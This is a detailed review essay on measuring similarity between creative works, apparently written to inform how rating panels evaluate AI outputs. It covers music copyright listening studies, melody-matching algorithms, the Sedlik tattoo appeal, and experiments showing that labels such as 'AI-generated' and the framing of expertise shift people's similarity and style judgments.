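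Yuan and colleagues averaged all listeners' similarity ratings for each case, then looked for the cut-off that best separated the infringing cases from the others. With full audio, the best cut-off matched the court in 83% of cases, or 33 of 40. Part of the gain over 57.9% comes from averaging, which cancels some individual error, and part from changing the cut-off. The similarity ratings also predicted the decisions better than the share of listeners who answered "infringes". The listeners seem to have been fairly good at ranking the pairs by similarity but poor at judging how much similarity the law treats as infringement.

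### What the pilot adds

The same group had earlier run a smaller study, *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020), in which 20 people judged 17 cases in all three versions. Individuals matched the court 58% of the time with full audio, 54% with melody only and 49% with lyrics only, similar to the later study's results.

The pilot also included control pairs, in which the defendant's song appeared beside a randomly chosen plaintiff's song from another case. Listeners were right on nearly 100% of these. The right answer for a random pair is always "no", so a person who never heard infringement anywhere would also get a perfect score. The control is useful only because the same people did say "yes" to other pairs. Based on the pilot's case-by-case results, they said "yes" to 57% of the full-audio pairs that courts had found infringing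 and to 41% of the pairs that courts had cleared. They easily told disputed songs from unrelated ones but were much worse at identifying which disputed songs courts had found infringing.

The pilot used a different panel on a subset of the cases and gave almost the same result as the 83%. Its average full-audio similarity ratings have an AUC of 0.80 against the court decisions, and a cut-off between 3.3 and 3.4 classifies 14 of the 17 cases (82%) correctly. The pilot's melody-only ratings have an AUC of only 0.58. Pooled judgments of full audio therefore look better than pooled judgments of the melody alone, although individual yes/no answers barely differ.

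Musicians were no better than other listeners in either study. In the pilot, 11 of the 20 participants reported substantial musical experience, and in the later study 11 of the 51 had more than two years of it. These groups are too small, and the threshold for musical experience too low, to show that musical training doesn't help. Yuan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

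Agreement with the court varied much more from case to case than from person to person. In some cases most of the panel disagreed with the court, and a larger panel wouldn't have fixed that. The best example is George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". In 1976 a judge found that Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" and called the two the very same song with different words, but only 25% of full-audio listeners in the pilot thought that it infringed.

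### Counting the notes that match

A computer can also compare two melodies, and its answer doesn't depend on who is listening. The simplest method that these studies used is percent melodic identity, or PMI, which Savage and colleagues developed from tools that biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. The program first moves both tunes into the same key and discards the rhythm, so that every note has the same length. It then lines up the two sequences of notes, inserting gaps where that gives a better fit, and counts the positions where the notes are identical. The score is

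$$\text{PMI} = 100 \times \frac{ID}{(L_1 + L_2)/2}$$

where $ID$ is the number of identical notes and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the two melodies. Here are two short invented melodies, one with eight notes and one with seven:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melody A | G | A | G | E | C | D | E | C |
| Melody B | G | A | G | E | – | D | E | D |

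Six notes match and the average length is 7.5, so the PMI is $100 \times 6/7.5 = 80\%$. Without the gap in the fifth position, only the first four notes would line up, and the score would be 53%. The gap lets the program match tunes that differ by an added or dropped note.

PMI does not measure instruments, harmony, words or rhythm, so Lund's manipulation of the performance would not affect it. It also counts every note equally, so a stock phrase that appears in hundreds of songs counts as much as an unusual one. Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009) tried to correct for this by weighting melodic patterns against a database of 14,063 pop songs. The best version of their algorithm agreed with the court in 18 of 20 cases. Savage and colleagues (2018) found that PMI, which needs no database, agreed with the court in 16 of the same 20 cases.

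All 20 of those cases were about melody. The 40 cases in the later study also included disputes over lyrics, rhythm and timbre (the colour of the sound), and PMI matched the court in 30 of the 40 (75%). Yuan and colleagues also tried Musly, an open-source program that compares the overall sound of two recordings, mainly their timbre. It matched the court in 27 of the 40 (68%).

Across the 40 cases, PMI correlated at 0.77 with the similarity ratings of people who heard only the melodies and at 0.41 with the ratings of people who heard the full audio, while Musly's correlations were below 0.07. But PMI depends on correct transcription of the melody. When the pilot's researchers corrected errors in the older transcriptions and left out a few cases, PMI got two decisions right that it had previously got wrong, and three wrong that it had previously got right.

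### Are the listeners really better than the algorithms?

The main claim of the 2023 study is that people agreed with the courts more often than the programs did, 83% to 75%. With 40 cases, that is a difference of three cases.

The cut-offs are a bigger problem. For each measure, the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on the 40 cases and then reported how well it worked on those same 40 cases. This flatters every measure, because the cut-off will fit the quirks of the sample. The pilot's own discussion said that the procedure had "probably overfit" the algorithms. The later study includes a partial check, since it also applied the cut-offs from earlier work:

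| Method | Cut-off | Matches with the court |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 44.6% (best for these 40 cases) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| PMI | 46.8% (from the pilot) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| PMI | 50% (from the 2018 study) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Musly | 43.0% (best for these 40 cases) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Musly | 32.8% (from the pilot) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Always "no" | none | 22 of 40 (55%) |

Each program matches the court in two or three fewer cases when its cut-off comes from an earlier sample, and even these tests favor the programs, because the earlier samples overlapped with the 40 cases. The study has no such test for the listeners. If their score fell by as much, they would match the court in about 30 cases, the same as the PMI's best score.

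The listeners' cut-off might transfer less well than PMI's, because people's use of a rating scale depends on what else they hear. "My Sweet Lord" and "He's So Fine" averaged 2.5 out of 5 in the pilot, where half of the pairs were unrelated songs. In the later study, which had no unrelated pairs, the two songs averaged less than 2. This is only one case, and the listeners were different, but the psychology of similarity predicts a drop.

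Yuan and colleagues also put the listeners' ratings and the algorithms' scores into one regression, which estimates how much each measure helps when the others are already included. Full-audio ratings and PMI had nearly identical z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error), at 2.02 and 1.99, and both only just passed the usual threshold for significance. Yuan and colleagues concluded that full-audio ratings were the best predictor, but the results better support the reading that listeners and note-counting each pick up something the other misses.

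The panel was also an odd choice. The first author recruited the participants, and 48 of the 51 were native Chinese speakers, while most of the songs were in English. Judge Frank argued in *Arnstein* that the listeners who count are the music's audience, and this panel wasn't the audience for most of the songs. Language could matter most in the lyrics-only version, where participants read verses in their second or third language. The lyrics-only result may also be weak because many of the disputes had little to do with the words.

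### Is the court's answer the right one?

All of these percentages depend on treating the court's decision as correct. That decision may not be a good standard for similarity, for several reasons, some of which would make the listeners look less accurate than they are.

Courts consider access as well as similarity. A defendant who never had access to the earlier song has not copied it, however close the songs are. In *Repp v. Webber*, over Andrew Lloyd Webber's "Phantom Song", the defence won because of lack of access. Listeners in the pilot rated the similarity of the two melodies at 4.35 out of 5 on average, the same as for a pair whose notes were 100% identical. Only 35% of them agreed with the court, but they hadn't been told about access, so the others' disagreement isn't good evidence that they judged similarity badly. *Selle v. Gibb*, about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", was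 also decided on access. The jury found for the plaintiff, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, so the "court's answer" in the data is the opposite of the one the lay listeners on the jury gave.

Two songs can also sound alike without either being copied, because they share something ordinary. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, two pieces of music had nearly identical drum patterns and sounds, and the judge dismissed the claim because two people could easily have come up with such a common pattern independently. Listeners would need to know what is common in the genre to reach the same answer.

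The disputes that reach a judgment are mostly hard cases, because lawsuits are expensive and people with a hopeless claim usually drop it, while those with a hopeless defence usually settle. The identical pair from the pilot, *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, got into the archive only because the publisher openly admitted the infringement and dropped the songwriter. A rate of 58% on a sample like this is therefore weak evidence of how people would do on a typical pair of songs, and we can't infer much about hard pairs from the near-perfect answers on random ones. Most AI outputs that a researcher collects will probably be harder to judge than the random pairs and easier than the court cases.

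Some decisions may be wrong. The jury in *Williams v. Gaye* found that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and the appeals court let the verdict stand over a dissent. Yuan and colleagues compared the short phrases that the Gaye family's expert had relied on and found a PMI of 45%, not significantly higher than expected for random melodies in the same scale. Other decisions are hard to code as a yes or a no. The data record *Swirsky v. Carey*, the source of Lund's first pair, as a finding of infringement, but the 2004 appeal only revived a lawsuit that a trial judge had thrown out.

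The pilot's researchers cautiously suggested that juries might decide more accurately if they heard full recordings. But accuracy here means agreement with earlier decisions, and if the people who made those decisions had heard recordings, the performance could have swayed them just as it swayed Lund's listeners. New listeners who hear the same recordings would then match the verdicts by repeating the same mistake. *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, a critique of the pilot on the musicology blog Musicologize, stresses how badly plaintiffs want juries to hear recordings and how hard it is for listeners to ignore the parts that the law doesn't protect. Nobody has yet repeated Lund's manipulation on all 40 cases to see whether the 83% agreement holds.

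Other researchers have also found that measured similarity predicts verdicts to some degree. Malandrino and colleagues (2022) report that some algorithms matched up to 88–90% of decisions in 50 well-known melody disputes. Laroche (2019) found that, under some circumstances, the measured similarity of two works is a good general indication of how likely a court is to find infringement. These results make it unlikely that verdicts are arbitrary, but they don't show that verdicts reflect what ordinary people hear. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia argue that there is nothing ordinary about how infringement is decided in practice.

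### The tattoo case

Judges have recently argued about the same question, as in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued over a tattoo of his 1989 portrait of Miles Davis, which shows the musician with his fingers over his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. The tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, had put the portrait on a friend's arm as a gift in 2017. She traced the photograph to make a stencil and did almost all of the shading freehand. The only question on appeal was whether she had taken too much from the photograph.

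The jurors had examined the tattoo in person, on the friend's arm. They found no substantial similarity between Sedlik's portrait and the tattoo, and none between the portrait and one sketch or four posts on social media. On January 2, 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the verdict. It would have overturned the verdict only if the evidence allowed just one reasonable conclusion and the jury had reached a different one. The panel didn't need to consider the extrinsic test because the jury had found no substantial similarity under the intrinsic test, which relies on lay impressions.

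Two of the three judges agreed with the result only because precedent required it. Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that the intrinsic test has fundamental flaws and that the court should consider dropping it. Judge Anthony Johnstone traced how the test had changed. The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards whose individual elements were mostly too common to protect but whose combination was not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. Johnstone argued that a test meant to protect the whole of a work's expression had lost its legal content over the years. In the court's summary of his opinion, the test is now "standardless" and invites juries to reach verdicts "unconstrained by copyright law".

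He also objected that the test treats the two sides unequally (Morgan Lewis, *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions*, 2026). A defendant who loses can often get an appeals court to look again through the extrinsic test, but a plaintiff has almost no recourse once a jury finds no intrinsic similarity. This imbalance hurts plaintiffs more if ordinary people lean towards "no infringement", as Yuan and colleagues' listeners did, because jurors' typical mistake would then be one that appeals courts rarely correct.

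There is also a serious case for lay judgment. The trial judge in *Sedlik* rejected the argument that the defence should have presented evidence of a different concept and feel, because the intrinsic test is meant to get an ordinary person's view without expert help. The panel added that reversing the jury would mean replacing its subjective interpretation with the judges' own, and nothing suggests that judges' impressions are better. Experts are not always neutral either. The dissenting judge in the "Blurred Lines" appeal complained that the Gaye family's musicologist had "cherry-picked brief snippets" to make the songs look alike. People with little musical training, who heard short clips and no testimony, ordered the 40 cases at least roughly as well as a program that counts notes.

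That last argument supports lay panels better than it supports juries. Researchers get 83% by averaging many ratings across many cases and choosing a cutoff afterwards. A jury sees one pair of works, has no other pairs to compare it with, and must say yes or no. The closest equivalent to a jury verdict in the data is a majority vote on the yes/no question. In the pilot, a majority of the full-audio listeners agreed with the court in 11 of the 17 cases, disagreed in four, and tied in two. Real jurors also deliberate and hear evidence, which may help, but no one has measured by how much.

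Lund considered several ways to help jurors, including expert evidence, special verdict forms and playing several recordings of the same composition. She doubted they would help much, because jurors may not understand what the law means by originality. The *Jotwell* reviewer wondered whether the United States should follow France and take such cases away from juries.

On June 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Sedlik* before a larger panel and vacated the January opinion. *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the decision led experts to expect the court to modify or abandon the intrinsic test. The larger panel heard argument on September 29, and Sedlik's lawyer urged it to end the test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*.

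## How far do labels, hints and earlier examples move a similarity rating?

Before jurors in a copyright trial compare the two works, they have usually heard whether the defendant copied, how hard the plaintiff worked and how much money is at stake, but they are legally expected to judge similarity from the works alone. Raters on a panel know less, but a rating form can still include a label such as "AI-generated", a sample pair with a suggested score, or a long run of earlier pairs. Any of these could change how a rater scores the same two works.

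### Hearing that one work is a copy

In Balganesh and colleagues' first experiment, 152 online workers rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7, in random order. The instructions told everyone to judge "entirely on a comparison of the works themselves". One group also read that the creator of the image on the right had copied from the one on the left, while the other group read that the creator had not known about the image on the left.

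The average rating was 4.28 in the group that read "did not know" and 4.61 in the group that read "copied", a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .009). The effect varied by image:

| Image pair | "Did not know" | "Copied" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Gothic | 4.84 | 4.83 | −0.01 |
| Father | 4.69 | 5.03 | +0.34 |
| Accordion | 4.10 | 4.43 | +0.33 |
| Pen Grid | 4.45 | 4.71 | +0.26 |
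| New Yorker | 3.64 | 3.85 | +0.21 |
| Rug 1 | 3.92 | 4.15 | +0.23 |
| Rug 2 | 4.08 | 4.65 | +0.57 |
| Rug 3 | 3.51 | 4.20 | +0.69 |

Only Rug 2 and Rug 3 showed a significant difference on their own, and without them the overall result is borderline (p = .068). Still, ratings for seven of the eight pairs shifted in the same direction, which suggests a small general effect that is larger for some images. Balganesh and colleagues chose pairs that were neither nearly identical nor unrelated, so ratings could easily shift. Near-duplicates would probably have shown a smaller effect.

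The experiment had no group that was told nothing about copying, so the 0.33 is the gap between groups given opposite information. Hearing "did not know" may have lowered ratings as much as hearing "copied" raised them. If so, a panel that sees one label when it should see none might be off by only half as much.

### Hearing how hard the creator worked

The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a 10-point scale. This time everyone knew that one photograph was a copy, and that a court could make the copier pay damages or stop copying if the two were substantially similar. Some participants read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others read that this had taken about ten minutes.

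The average similarity rating was 7.21 for the two-month photograph and 6.71 for the ten-minute one (p = .030). For the two-month photograph, 28.7% of people gave a 9 or 10 and 17.4% gave a 5 or less, compared with 20.1% and 25.9% for the ten-minute one. Copyright law gives no extra protection for hard work, and the hours spent on a photograph don't change how much another photograph looks like it.

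Two further groups read about sales of the original. One was told that sales had fallen by over 60% since the copy appeared, and the other that sales had not changed. Their ratings did not differ significantly (p = .970). These two groups had only 141 people, compared with 352 in the effort groups, so the result is weak evidence that people care about effort but not about lost income. If the lost-sales effect were as large as the effort effect, a comparison of this size would miss it about seven times in ten.

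The groups were unequal because the researchers saw no effect of lost sales in the first batch of results and assigned the remaining participants to the effort groups. That was a sensible way to save money, but collecting more data for one comparison after seeing the results makes a p-value of .030 somewhat less convincing.

### Attention or motive?

Balganesh and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is confirmation bias, in which a person who hears that an image is a copy looks for similarities, finds them, and spends less time looking for differences. The second is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want. Someone who disapproves of copying may want the copier to lose and so may rate the works as more similar.

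The experiment with eight image pairs fits attention better than motive. Its participants read nothing about lawsuits or damages, so as far as they knew, a high rating would not punish anyone. The photograph experiment is meant to isolate motive. All its participants knew about the copying, so they had the same reason to look for similarities, and only the effort differed. They also knew that a high rating could lead to liability.

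The effort story could also change what people notice, which weakens the case for motive. If a photograph took two months to set up, the photographer presumably chose its lighting, pose and background on purpose. A rater who sees the same lighting and pose in the copy may then treat them as important shared features, whereas she would have treated them as accidents in a ten-minute snapshot. In Tversky's terms, the shared features stand out more. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the effort without mentioning liability, or vary the liability while holding the effort constant.

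### Hearing that an AI made it

Avery and Schuster's *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025) varied who made the alleged copy rather than how the original was made. In July 2023, the researchers showed 397 US residents a story about a fictional painter, Jessica Cassatt, and a large company that wanted a marketing image "in the style of Jessica Cassatt". The company hired a freelance designer in one version and used an AI art generator in the other. In both, Cassatt saw the advertisement and sued. Both groups saw the same images. The researchers also swapped which image was the original for half of the participants and used a second set of images for some, so no single picture could explain the result.

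Before the legal questions, participants read that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style and that two works are not substantially similar if style is all they share. They then answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

| Statement or quality | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| As the original artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |
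| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| Overall resemblance to the original | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| The new image took more effort than the original | 2.32 | 1.19 |
| Creating the new image was ethical | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Using it was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |

Ratings on the three legal questions each rose by 0.72 to 0.86 points (p < .001). Resemblance rose by only 0.29 (p = .06, or .44 after correcting for the number of questions). People also rated the image as less beautiful and less creative when they thought an AI had made it.

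Avery and Schuster repeated the study with new participants in October 2023 and made the company a small business, in case the earlier result might have reflected dislike of big companies that use AI. Average agreement that the works were substantially similar was 2.29 for the human designer and 2.92 for the AI (p = .01). Willingness to sue was 2.09 for the human and 2.92 for the AI, and willingness to find infringement was 1.95 and 2.77. All the averages were lower than in July, but the gaps were almost as large.

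Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, independently found that people were more likely to call a work infringing, and less likely to accept a fair use defence, when its description said that an AI had generated it. Their questionnaire, Monash University's *Art Appreciation Testing Instrument* (2025), has a different weakness, because the descriptions given to the two groups differed by more than a label. The human version of a dispute says only that the defendant "created a painting", while the AI version adds that he typed in prompts for, say, a surreal scene of figures and flowers. This added detail probably doesn't explain the extra findings of infringement, since it makes the work sound independently made, if anything.

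### Why did the legal question move more?

A significant shift on one question and a non-significant shift on another do not prove that the two shifts differ. In Avery and Schuster's first study, the shift on the legal question was 0.43 points larger than the shift on the resemblance question. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors if people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, which is suggestive at best, and about 2.5 if the answers have a more realistic correlation of 0.5. So the difference is probably real.

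The simplest explanation is that participants answered the "substantially similar" question based on whether they thought Cassatt should win, rather than on how similar the works were. They seem to have applied that same opinion to the questions about suing and finding infringement. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers go together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for the three. People who thought the AI image was an unfair shortcut would then have had a reason to agree with all three statements.

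The instruction about style left room for that opinion to affect the ratings. To answer the legal question of substantial similarity, a person has to start from how alike the images look and subtract whatever is only style. Participants rated the human designer's image at 3.81 for resemblance and 2.60 for substantial similarity, a deduction of 1.21. For the AI image, the deduction was 0.78. Nobody can look up the right deduction, so a generous rater and a harsh one can both feel that they are following the instructions. Resemblance is also a matter of opinion, but raters can judge it directly from the images on the screen.

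Part of the shift may come from the wording of the stories rather than from prejudice. In both stories, the maker drew on a "broad art knowledge base, which included Jessica's paintings". For a human designer, that means having seen the paintings, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI had stored them, which would make copying more likely. That is relevant to whether copying happened, the first step in *Arnstein*, but it doesn't make the two images any more alike. Avery and Schuster say that they did not design the study to separate such mechanisms, and they do not argue that the bias is unjust.

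However, the participants who rated the rugs answered a question that didn't involve the law, and their similarity ratings still moved. A form that asks only about resemblance should therefore reduce the effect of a label but not remove it.

### Author labels on literary style

In a typical evaluation of a language model, readers judge whether a passage has the right style, which is quite different from judging images in a lawsuit. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested how labels affect that judgment using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, such as a sonnet, a Cockney version and a version in abusive language, and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in each style from a short instruction. Then 556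 people each saw five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style.

| Labels on the passages | People | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 55.3% |
| Correct | 185 | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 185 | 61.5% |

Readers without labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Compared with this group, correct labels lowered support for GPT-4 by 7.5 percentage points, which erased its lead, while swapped labels that credited its passages to Queneau raised support by 6.2 points. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points, or an odds ratio of 1.75.

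The two labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so they named the writer as well as marking the text as human or AI. Some readers may have been reacting to a famous name, or reasoning that the man who invented these exercises would know how to do them. Haverals and Martin got the same pattern with more neutral wording, but they tested it only on language models, which reacted to the original labels about two and a half times as strongly as people did. How much of the human effect comes from Queneau's name is still unknown.

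One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it appeared under Queneau's name. In the exercise in apocope, or cutting off the ends of words, GPT-4's version gained 22 points from the false label. Apocope is harder to check than a lipogram because readers have to decide for themselves how much of a word to cut.

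The explanation is plausible, but it mostly rests on one exercise, the lipogram. With about 30 people per group, the shift for any single exercise has a standard error of 11 to 13 points. Most of the variation between exercises, including the largest shift of 33 points for "Tactile", could be noise around the same average effect. The lipogram's shift is about three standard errors below that average, which is harder to attribute to noise.

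Labels also affect ratings of quality. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 people rated six short stories. AI-written stories got ratings about 3% higher when people believed that a human had written them. People also rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality than the human ones, so they can apparently favor human authorship and still prefer the AI's text.

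### Pointing out the similarities

Hints direct raters to particular similarities, whereas labels only identify who made a work. Plaintiffs' lawyers routinely give such hints, and rating forms do so when they highlight matching phrases. Lee and Moshirnia designed an experiment to test whether ordinary people call two works substantially similar more often when told what the alleged similarities are. They expected that people would. If so, they argued, courts are measuring the reaction of a "litigation audience" and not a lay one, and the test in *Arnstein* may need replacing. They do not seem to have published the results.

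The nearest published evidence is *Do Experts Matter?* (2022), an earlier experiment, also by Lee and Moshirnia, on expert testimony in a simulated music case. When each side had its own musicologist, the testimony had little or no effect on mock jurors. A single court-appointed expert did have a significant effect on those without musical training or knowledge.

Highlighting a phrase on a rating form is more like testimony from the court's expert than from one of two opposing experts, because the source seems neutral and nobody argues against it. Highlighting would therefore probably move ratings, especially those of raters who know little about the author. This is a guess that extends a finding about music to text, and the abstract does not give the size of the effect.

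Some of these shifts are justified. If a rater misses a copied sentence in a 300-word passage until a highlight points it out, her derivativeness score goes up because she now knows more. The same highlight could distort a rating of stylistic closeness, since she may start to score the shared wording instead of the style. It would also defeat the purpose of a study of whether ordinary readers notice copying.

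### Numbers and neighbouring items

Anchoring, in its narrow sense, is a shift in judgment toward an earlier number or item. Balganesh and colleagues mention it as one possible explanation for the results of their first experiment. People may start from the idea that copies look very much like originals and then adjust too little for the differences they see. The experiment could not test this explanation because participants saw no starting number.

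The best-known experiments on anchoring tested numerical estimates, not similarity ratings. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. When participants went on to estimate the percentage, the median answer was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. Expertise does little to prevent this effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, against about five for those who rolled a 3.

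A rating form does something similar when it shows a reference score, such as "a typical imitation gets a 5" or the output of a similarity program. The score should influence raters less than the wheel did, because a rater can read both passages, while few people have any idea how many African countries belong to the UN. Its influence should be strongest on the pairs she finds hardest to judge, which are the pairs where human raters are needed most.

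The first thing people see can have the same effect without an explicit hint. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product starting from 1. The median guess was 2,250 for the version starting from 8 and 512 for the version starting from 1, while the right answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little. Likewise, a rater who sees a nearly identical pair first and gives it a 6 will judge the rest of the batch against that pair.

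The previous item also affects a rating, but the direction is harder to predict. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic Medals as Fruits of Comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher if the gymnast before them had scored well. In a follow-up experiment, experienced judges moved their scores towards the previous performance when they thought of the two athletes as alike, and away from it when they thought of them as different. By that logic, two imitations of Hemingway in a row would get more similar scores, while an unrelated control passage might make the next imitation look closer than it is. The second prediction fits the higher similarity ratings that "My Sweet Lord" got in the batch with unrelated songs.

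None of these experiments measured similarity ratings, so their effect sizes don't carry over to a 7-point scale. But even a small effect of the previous rating would matter. If each rating moved a tenth of the way towards the one before it, a pair that deserves a 4 would get 4.3 after a 7 and 3.7 after a 1. If every rater saw the pairs in the same order, the panel's average for that pair would be wrong by 0.3, about as much as hearing "copied" moved the ratings of the images. If each rater got a different random order, the errors would mostly cancel in the average and only make the raters look less consistent. Balganesh and colleagues and Haverals and Martin both randomized the order, so earlier items can't explain their label effects.

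### How large are the shifts?

A shift of 0.7 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much raters normally differ. The table therefore compares each shift with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rater's score is from the group average. Balganesh and colleagues did not report standard deviations, so the two figures for their study are estimates calculated from their significance tests.

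| Comparison | Shift | Standard deviation | Shift as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copied" or "did not know" (1 to 7) | 0.33 | about 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Two months' work or ten minutes' (1 to 10) | 0.50 | about 2.2 | 0.2 |
| AI or human, substantial similarity (0 to 6) | 0.72 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| AI or human, the same question in the replication | 0.63 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| AI or human, plain resemblance (0 to 6) | 0.29 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

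The "copied" effect in the top row would be a smaller share of the spread for a single rating, because each person's score there is an average over eight pairs, and averages vary less than single ratings. In the other rows, the labels moved ratings by between a fifth and two-fifths of the ordinary spread. If one random person heard that an AI made Cassatt's rival image and another heard that a designer did, the first would give the higher score for substantial similarity about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For plain resemblance, it would be about 55%.

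An individual rater's judgment therefore depends much more on who the rater is than on the label. What the rater sees or hears can matter even more. In Lund's experiment, a new musical arrangement reversed most listeners' verdicts, a much larger effect than any label has had.

Averaging a panel's ratings reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error that every rater shares. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the average of 25 raters has a standard error of 0.36, so a label effect of 0.72 is twice the standard error the study would report. The effect and the standard error are equal at about six raters, compared with about 29 for plain resemblance and 19 for the photographer's effort. Many panels are larger than that, and their error bars will not account for the label's effect.

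Labels matter even more when the result is reported as a winner. Haverals and Martin's readers were close to evenly split on the unlabelled passages, so it didn't take a large shift to change the outcome. On the same 30 pairs of texts, GPT-4 won with swapped labels and narrowly lost with correct ones.

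## Are expert readers better than general readers at judging style?

When raters see no labels, their judgment of style depends on what they notice in the text. Fiction writers ought to notice more than people who only read fiction, but musicians judging songs agreed with court decisions no more often than other listeners did. Trained and untrained readers do judge prose differently, but it is hard to tell whose judgments are better, because most of the evidence on literary style covers only how much raters agree with each other, not how often they are right.

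### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest comparison. The figures here come from its 2026 revision, which has many more general readers. The revision covers 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang.

The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for an MFA, a master's degree, in creative writing. For each imitation, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a summary of one further excerpt, then turned that summary into a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

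The researchers tested the models under two conditions. The first was in-context prompting, which means asking a model for a style through instructions and examples. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief as the writers. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen material. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the excerpt to be imitated out of the training data but included the rest of the same book, so a model could pick up the vocabulary of the neighbouring pages.

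Readers then saw one human and one AI imitation side by side without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the original excerpt and chose the imitation closer to it "in voice and style". For quality, they chose the better-written passage without seeing the original. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Together they made 10,920 judgments, half about style and half about quality.

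| Question | AI text | Experts who chose the AI | Odds ratio | General readers who chose the AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Prompted | 17–38% | 0.16 | 46–54% | 1.06 |
| Style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 8.16 | 80% | 16.65 |
| Quality | Prompted | 19–43% | 0.13 | 50–62% | 1.82 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | 58% | 1.87 | 70% | 5.42 |

The ranges cover the three prompted models. Experts clearly preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, while general readers were evenly split on style and preferred the AI on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI on both style and quality. General readers preferred it by a wider margin, though the two groups differed by only six percentage points on style (p = .021).

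Where the odds ratio was 8.16, experts picked the AI 74% of the time, a little under three times as often as they picked the human. The odds ratios therefore make the choices look more lopsided than they were.

The fine-tuning result comes from only 30 AI passages, one per author, each paired with three human ones. The confidence intervals account for the same reader judging many pairs but not for the same AI passage appearing in several, so they are probably too narrow. Still, readers favoured the AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors, so a few unusually good AI passages couldn't explain the result.

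GPT-4o corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned outputs, and the researchers generated a new passage when one left out part of the content or copied the original. They describe no similar clean-up of the human passages, and one printed in the paper misspells "fantasizing". This difference in editing probably affected ratings of quality more than ratings of style.

### Why general readers disagreed with each other

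For style in the prompted passages, the experts' kappa was 0.58 and the general readers' was 0.10. The last two columns below are estimated from the shares in the previous table, assuming that kappa compares choices of "the AI" with choices of "the human".

| AI text | Readers | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.58 | 59% | 83% |
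| Prompted | General readers | 0.10 | 50% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 0.54 | 62% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 0.26 | 68% | 77% |

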